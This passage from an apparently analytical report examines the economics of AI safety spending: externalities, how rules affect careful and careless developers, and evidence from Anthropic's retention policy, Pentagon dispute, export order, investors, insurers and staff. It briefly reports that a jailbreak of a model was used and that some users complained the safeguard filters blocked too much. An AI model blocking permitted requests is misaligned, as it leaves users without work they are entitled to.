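Tsoy also finds that the developer may spend less on safety than would be best even for the industry, because its customers keep part of the benefit when they negotiate the price. Competition between those customers tends to raise the developer's spending, since each wants to be safer than its rivals. How much real customers will pay for safety is an empirical question.

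### Harm to people who can't buy or sue

Suppose each accident also does $120 million of harm to people who aren't customers and can't sue, such as fraud victims who can't show which model a criminal used. The full cost of an accident is then $160 million, and the best level of safety spending for society as a whole is $40 million.

| Yearly safety spending | Expected accidents | Cost to the company, including spending | Harm to outsiders | Total cost |
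|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 0.5 | $40 million | $60 million | $100 million |
| $40 million | 0.25 | $50 million | $30 million | $80 million |

Doubling the budget costs an extra $20 million. That returns $10 million to the company and $40 million to society as a whole, so the company ends up $10 million worse off and society $20 million better off. A company that cares only about profit won't spend the extra money, even if it understands the risk perfectly.

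Contracts rarely close this gap. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that a contract can divide losses between a developer and the business using its model, but it doesn't cover the person harmed. Bankruptcy widens the gap, because a company can't pay more than it has. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes making frontier developers insure against catastrophes. Insurers would demand minimum precautions, and they have less reason than developers to trade safety for speed.

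Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophes, and its main measure of welfare doesn't count harm to consumers from accidents. Those omissions matter most for the risks that frontier safety laws address. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates that a planner acting for all of society would give up at least 10 per cent of consumption each year to avoid existential risk, even if the risk were as low as AI researcher Yann LeCun's very low estimates. Actual spending on AI safety is close to zero by comparison. But the 10 per cent is what avoiding the risk would be worth, not what researchers could usefully spend, and no one can guarantee that the spending would avoid it.

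### What a rule does to a careful company

The two-company race can also show how a rule affects a company that is more careful than its rival. Assume that *μ* = 1, and that the careful company starts with a safety level of 0.8 and its rival with 0.4. Each raises its level only if a rule forces it to.

| Rule | Careful company's safety | Rival's safety | Careful company's chance of winning | Chance of disaster |
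|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.4 | 18% | 53% |
| Both must reach 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 32% | 34% |
| Both must add 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 18% | 43% |
| Both must reach 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% | 10% |
| Only the careful company must reach 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 12.5% | 54% |

A minimum safety requirement that the careful company already meets slows only its rival. If both must add the same amount of safety spending, their relative position doesn't change, and Gan notes that equal compliance preserves the order in which developers arrive. A rule that doesn't constrain the rival, perhaps because the rival is abroad or cheats without being caught, hurts the careful company and can even raise the overall risk, because the less careful company wins more often.

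These results assume that the careful company doesn't lower its safety level. If it dropped to the 0.6 minimum, it would have an even chance of winning, but the risk of disaster would be 40 per cent instead of 34. A published standard could encourage that drop by making 0.6 look sufficient.

The effect of a safety rule also depends on whether it covers developers or the businesses that use their models. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, find that a weak minimum safety standard for those businesses alone can make the final product less safe, because the developer cuts its own safety spending, knowing its customers must make up the difference. Suitable minimums for both can leave both better off, because each can rely on the other to do its part. Tsoy finds no such backfiring in a model with competing customers and a different cost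 of safety, so whether a weak rule backfires depends on details nobody has measured.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) considers subsidies for developers' computing. It finds that, under many assumptions, a subsidy does more for safety if it goes to the less careful developer, because the careful one won't cut as many corners to keep up.

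## Whether safety spending wins customers, contracts and investors

If safety work brought in more money than it cost, developers would pay for it without laws or pledges. In Tsoy's model, they do so because business customers pay more for safer AI. Evidence of whether this happens in practice has to come from customers, governments, investors, insurers and staff, whose money or labour developers need. Most of the evidence concerns Anthropic, which markets itself on safety and had to describe its business to investors.

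Anthropic says in its prospectus that its "safety-focused positioning" may attract businesses, and that a safety lapse could therefore hurt it more than other developers. Both are assertions by a company selling shares, and lawyers would probably have added the second even if nobody had measured the effect. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* also considers safety central to the brand, and expects failures to hurt Anthropic through lawsuits, slower deployments or lost trust among business customers. The forecast is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that safety has won sales.

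### What business buyers ask for

In 2024 the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed 600 IT decision-makers at American companies. They cited "security and safety" most often as a reason for switching to another language model (46 per cent), followed by price (44 per cent), performance (42 per cent) and extra capabilities (41 per cent).

The survey only weakly supports the commercial claim. Respondents cited the four reasons almost equally often, and the top one combined two different concerns. A bank worried about leaking its clients' data would have given the same answer as one worried about helping a terrorist. Menlo itself attributed Anthropic's gains that year to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which some companies adopted when it became the best model available.

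By 2026 buyers were talking mostly about cost. Uber used up its annual AI budget in four months, according to *AI's free-for-all era may be coming to an end* (Nolan, 2026). Schneider Electric's chief AI officer told Nolan that the company now tries to use cheaper models for tasks where it can. A technology executive quoted in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". In *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, the research firm Forrester names trust alongside cost among enterprises' concerns, but trust can mean anything from data privacy to steady prices.

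Procurement rules are better evidence than opinions because a supplier that fails them can't sell to that buyer. A large company's security department typically sends a long questionnaire and asks for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant describes and tests the supplier's controls over customers' data. Some buyers also ask for ISO 42001, the management standard for AI. Microsoft, for example, has required it of some suppliers whose AI systems it considers sensitive.

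A certificate can win a contract, and if it costs $200,000 and the contract is worth $10 million, it pays for itself at once. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft also hold ISO 42001 certificates for some of their AI services, so Anthropic's doesn't set it apart. Exceeding the requirement doesn't help a developer in procurement either, because a company could double its spending on biological red-teaming and still give the same answers to the buyer's questionnaire.

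### Claude Fable's data-retention rule

Before Fable, some businesses had zero data retention, which meant Anthropic didn't keep their prompts or Claude's answers. Anthropic withdrew this arrangement for Fable and Mythos on 9 June 2026. According to its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, Anthropic would keep prompts and answers for 30 days on every platform that offered the models. Consumers saw no change, because Anthropic already kept their conversations for safety purposes.

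The records help Anthropic find and fix jailbreaks. Some attackers also use login credentials stolen from legitimate customers, and this is hard to detect without monitoring traffic. But for a bank or a hospital, a stored copy of its confidential text is a risk, because a hacker could steal it or a court could demand it.

Within days, Anthropic admitted in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the data retention rule "carries real costs for us with customers". On 1 September it announced a replacement developed with more than 100 customers in fields such as finance, health care and law. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes a system that still checks for misuse but stores the data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could again use Fable with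 zero retention. By 23 November enterprise customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers, as Bonifacic reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (2026).

This is good evidence that a safety measure put buyers off, because Anthropic, the seller, said so and then paid engineers to fix the problem. It doesn't show that buyers dislike safety, since they objected to one method of monitoring. Anthropic found another method that took more work but gave buyers more privacy.

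Restrictions on who can use Claude and where have also cost Anthropic business. Amodei wrote in February 2026 that the company had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Anthropic's terms also exclude Greater China, which some banks take to include Hong Kong. Nolan reported that JPMorgan removed Claude from its Hong Kong staff's tools after Goldman Sachs made a similar decision.

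### Safety or a better model

Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026, then grew by a little under half in the third. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to Fable's retention rule, customers' dislike of several Claude Opus models and OpenAI's impressive Astra, and mentions claims that demand dips in summer. The retention rule is the only safety measure among these, and it reduced sales. The summer's break-ins may also have put off some customers, though Mowshowitz doesn't list them.

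Outsiders can't separate these causes, partly because they overlapped. On 1 September, Anthropic published the system card for Fable 5.1 and resumed offering zero retention to eligible customers. OpenAI began releasing Astra early that month. A rise in Fable's sales in September could have come from the better model or the better terms, and a fall could have come from Astra.

Anthropic could get closer to an answer with its own data. Suppose that in the month after Fable's launch, customers without zero-retention agreements moved 40 per cent of their usage to it, while customers with them moved 25 per cent. The second group includes many cautious banks, which might have been slower anyway. If that group had also lagged by 5 percentage points after an earlier launch, when both groups kept their usual terms, the rule would account for about 10 of the 15 points. Anthropic has not published such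 a comparison, and nobody has published one for a measure that might attract customers.

One piece of evidence that values affect sales comes from consumers. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon in February 2026, hours after the government punished Anthropic for refusing the Pentagon's terms. People called for a boycott, and the research firm Sensor Tower measured a spike in ChatGPT uninstalls, Nolan reported. Given the timing, the deal probably caused the spike. But those users were reacting to a widely publicised political decision, and few would have noticed a change in OpenAI's testing budget.

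Anthropic has also announced partnerships with the technology services companies TCS and DXC to bring Claude to banks, airlines and other regulated industries. A reputation for caution should help most with such customers, but the partnerships could equally reflect Claude's skill at programming.

### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

Anthropic risked losing the Pentagon, a large customer, to keep two limits on how the military could use its models. It had loosened its terms for national security work, but its contracts still ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept, and the company refused the day before.

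President Trump then told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and in early March Hegseth formally declared the company a supply-chain risk. The department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the government's reasons from the later court opinion. Officials cited the refusal and Anthropic's ability to change the model's guardrails and weights. They also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which raised concern that Anthropic might disable its software.

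Anthropic replied that it had no remote "kill switch" and that the executive's question had been misunderstood. It called the designation unlawful retaliation. Because the government had relied on two statutes, Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts on 9 March, and the courts have disagreed with each other.

- In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on 27 March while the case continued, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic. She found that officials had wanted to make "a public example" of the company for criticising the government, as ABC News reported in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).
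- In Washington, the federal appeals court refused in April to suspend the other designation. It upheld that designation by two votes to one on 25 September, ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported. The majority held that the 2018 procurement law covers a supplier who restricts a product's function for good reasons as well as bad ones. Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that the law targets deception and sabotage, not a contractor who is open about its restrictions.

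On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

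The courts also disagree about the cause. Lin found that the government was mainly punishing criticism. The appeals court found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for supporting more AI regulation. On either account, Anthropic lost government business because of a position it took for safety reasons. But that position consisted of two contract clauses, which cost almost nothing to write, so we can learn little from the case about the return on spending for tests or filters.

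### How much revenue the dispute cost

Anthropic's executives gave estimates under oath in March, which The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* lists.

| What was at stake | Executives' estimate |
|---|---|
| Total revenue in 2026 | Down by "multiple billions of dollars" |
| Existing and expected Pentagon contracts | More than $150 million a year |
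| A partner that switched to a rival model for a government project | More than $100 million in expected sales |
| Disrupted negotiations with financial institutions | About $180 million |
| One paused contract | $15 million |
| One contract cut from $10 million | $5 million |

The last four rows are the best evidence of lost business outside the Pentagon, because they describe particular customers. One financial technology company said it was unwilling to commit to spending more on Claude because of the Pentagon situation, which is fairly direct evidence of cause. The four amounts total about $300 million, or 0.9 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Some of that revenue was never certain, and some of the disrupted negotiations may have resumed.

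The executives' estimate of billions was a forecast, made while they were asking a judge for urgent protection, which usually requires showing harm that money can't repair later. The judge then blocked part of the government's action within three weeks, so nobody can know what would have happened without the order. In March, Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, told Fortune (2026) that businesses were putting "pencils down" on projects with Anthropic. But in April, Anthropic passed OpenAI in number of business customers for the first time, according to data from the payments company Ramp that Axios reported.

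Anthropic's sales grew despite the designation. The overall figures don't show whether they would have grown faster without it, or whether the publicity helped with customers who admired the refusal.

### The June export order

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. A US official confirmed the letter to Bloomberg, according to *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

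The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable. It replied that the technique had found only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review, as Miller reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

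Anthropic has not given a figure for lost revenue. Its second-quarter revenue averaged $127 million a day, or about $2.3 billion over 18 days. If the two new models would have added 5 per cent to that, which is a guess, Anthropic lost about $115 million in revenue because of the order. The order may also reduce future sales abroad. David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst, told Fortune (2026) that foreign customers might gradually leave. Nolan called the order a clear example of Europe's dependence on American technology, and reported that people at a Paris conference the following week were discussing how Europe could become independent in AI.

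Anthropic lost business in the Pentagon case because it insisted on a restriction, and again in June because officials thought its restrictions were too weak. If Anthropic's understanding is right, the export order is among the best evidence that safeguards have commercial value, since a filter that officials trusted might have kept two products on sale. But Anthropic says its filters were already unusually strong, and some users had complained that they blocked too much. Stronger safeguards may not protect a company from a government that demands perfect ones or already distrusts it.

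Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its public positions on AI safety could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". According to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026), the filing mentions investigations, selective enforcement, worse treatment in government contracts, unfavourable visa decisions for staff and a possible return of the export controls. Anthropic expects to keep speaking out on AI policy anyway.

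### Investors

Anthropic presents safety to investors as part of its identity. On the cover of its prospectus, it calls its status as a public benefit corporation "consistent with" its commitment to safety. It also describes a trust of financially disinterested people, some with expertise in AI safety, who can choose a majority of the directors. Later in the prospectus, Anthropic discusses safety mainly as a source of risk. It concedes that its safeguards are "incomplete" and that people have got around them, according to ABC News in *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). It also warns that its public statements about the dangers of AI "may be used against us in litigation", as quoted in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026).

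Investors also learn that safety won't slow Anthropic down much. Mowshowitz reads the company as saying that it will lose to its rivals unless AI helps build better AI, and that it won't slow its own progress unless the whole industry does.

Analysts don't appear to value safety separately. The data firm PitchBook (2026) scored Anthropic 8.2 out of 10 in June, based on revenue quality, capital efficiency, governance, independence in computing and the durability of its competitive advantage. The scorecard has no separate category for safety, though safety could affect the governance score, which has a weight of 20 per cent, or the revenue score if it keeps customers loyal.

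Some investors worried when Anthropic defied the Pentagon. One told Bloomberg that the refusal could make the company look hostile and anti-American, while others supported the company whatever it decided (*Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic's AI Business*). Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, told a court that the government's actions would make it more expensive for the company to raise money.

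Even if they did, Anthropic could still raise plenty of money. It was valued at $380 billion in February, two weeks before the refusal, and by September it was preparing to go public at a valuation in the trillions. The designation, the export order and the break-ins all happened between those two valuations. Mowshowitz calculates from the prospectus that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand. Its rapid revenue growth explains most of the higher valuation, so the rise doesn't show that investors rewarded the refusal or ignored the break-ins.

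The effect of a single incident on a private company's value is hard to measure because the company has no daily share price. Mowshowitz estimated from prediction markets that Anthropic's expected value fell by about 4 per cent after its third-quarter results, but that was a reaction to growth rather than to a safety incident. Once Anthropic's shares trade on Nasdaq, analysts can compare their movement after a safety incident with that of similar companies. If the company were valued at $1 trillion and its shares fell 3 percentage points more than the rest of the market, that would mean investors expected the incident to cost $30 billion.

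Measuring how investors respond to safety would require separating it from quality. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value on 8 February 2023, after its Bard chatbot made a factual error in an advertisement. Investors were probably worried about losing the search market to Microsoft rather than about harm to people.

### Insurers

Insurance could turn safety into a measurable saving through lower premiums. Suppose an AI product has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing a $5 million loss. An insurer needs at least $100,000 a year to cover it. If testing and repairs halve the chance, the insurer can charge $50,000 less, and a $30,000 test pays for itself in the first year. This works only if the insurer can tell tested products from untested ones and has enough past claims to estimate the difference in risk.

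Some insurers tie cover to safety evaluations. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, offers cover for AI agents that pass an audit against its own standard. Armilla, which works with insurers at Lloyd's of London, assesses an AI system before covering losses from its failures. Both mainly serve businesses that build or use AI products. An AI company can plausibly tell customers that an evaluated product will save them money on insurance, but neither firm has yet published enough data on premiums and claims to show how much.

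Other insurers have chosen to avoid the risk. Standard policy wording introduced in January 2026 lets American insurers exclude generative AI from general liability cover. Such an exclusion applies however carefully a model has been tested, so it removes the insurance incentive to test.

Frontier developers' worst accidents could also be too big to insure. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might not have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic had considered using investors' money to settle claims. A discount on a $300 million policy gives a developer little reason to prevent a disaster costing $100 billion.

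### Hiring and departures

A good reputation could save a developer a lot on staff. Nobody has shown that it lets Anthropic pay less than it otherwise would, but a 5 per cent reduction would save the company about $315 million a year at the rate it spent on personnel in the first half of 2026.

The best-known figures on hiring and retention come from a 2025 study of career records by the investment firm SignalFire. It found that 80 per cent of the people who had joined Anthropic at least two years earlier were still there, compared with 78 per cent at Google DeepMind, 67 per cent at OpenAI and 64 per cent at Meta. Engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as engineers at Anthropic were to leave for OpenAI. These figures don't establish that safety spending was the cause. Anthropic's shares were rising fast, which gives employees a strong reason to join and stay,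 and its retention rate was only two points higher than DeepMind's.

The reasons people give for leaving are more direct evidence of cause. Jan Leike left OpenAI complaining that the Superalignment team lacked computing power, and joined Anthropic less than two weeks later to continue similar work. OpenAI's failure to give the team the computing power it had promised therefore helped a competitor recruit one of the field's leading researchers. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in March 2026 over its deal with the Pentagon, saying that surveillance and lethal autonomy had deserved more deliberation.

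Other cases are less clear. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in August 2024 to focus on alignment, but said that OpenAI's leaders had supported such research. Some prominent researchers also move to OpenAI. Noam Shazeer, who helped lead Google's work on Gemini, announced in June 2026 that he was joining the company, after its dispute with the Superalignment team and its Pentagon deal had been widely reported.

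A company that recruits people by promising to be careful can also disappoint them. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research and was the first author of its 2025 paper on jailbreak filters, resigned in February 2026. In a public letter, Sharma described repeatedly seeing how hard it is to let "our values govern our actions", but didn't accuse Anthropic of breaking a specific promise. The letter is therefore weaker evidence than Leike's complaint about computing power.
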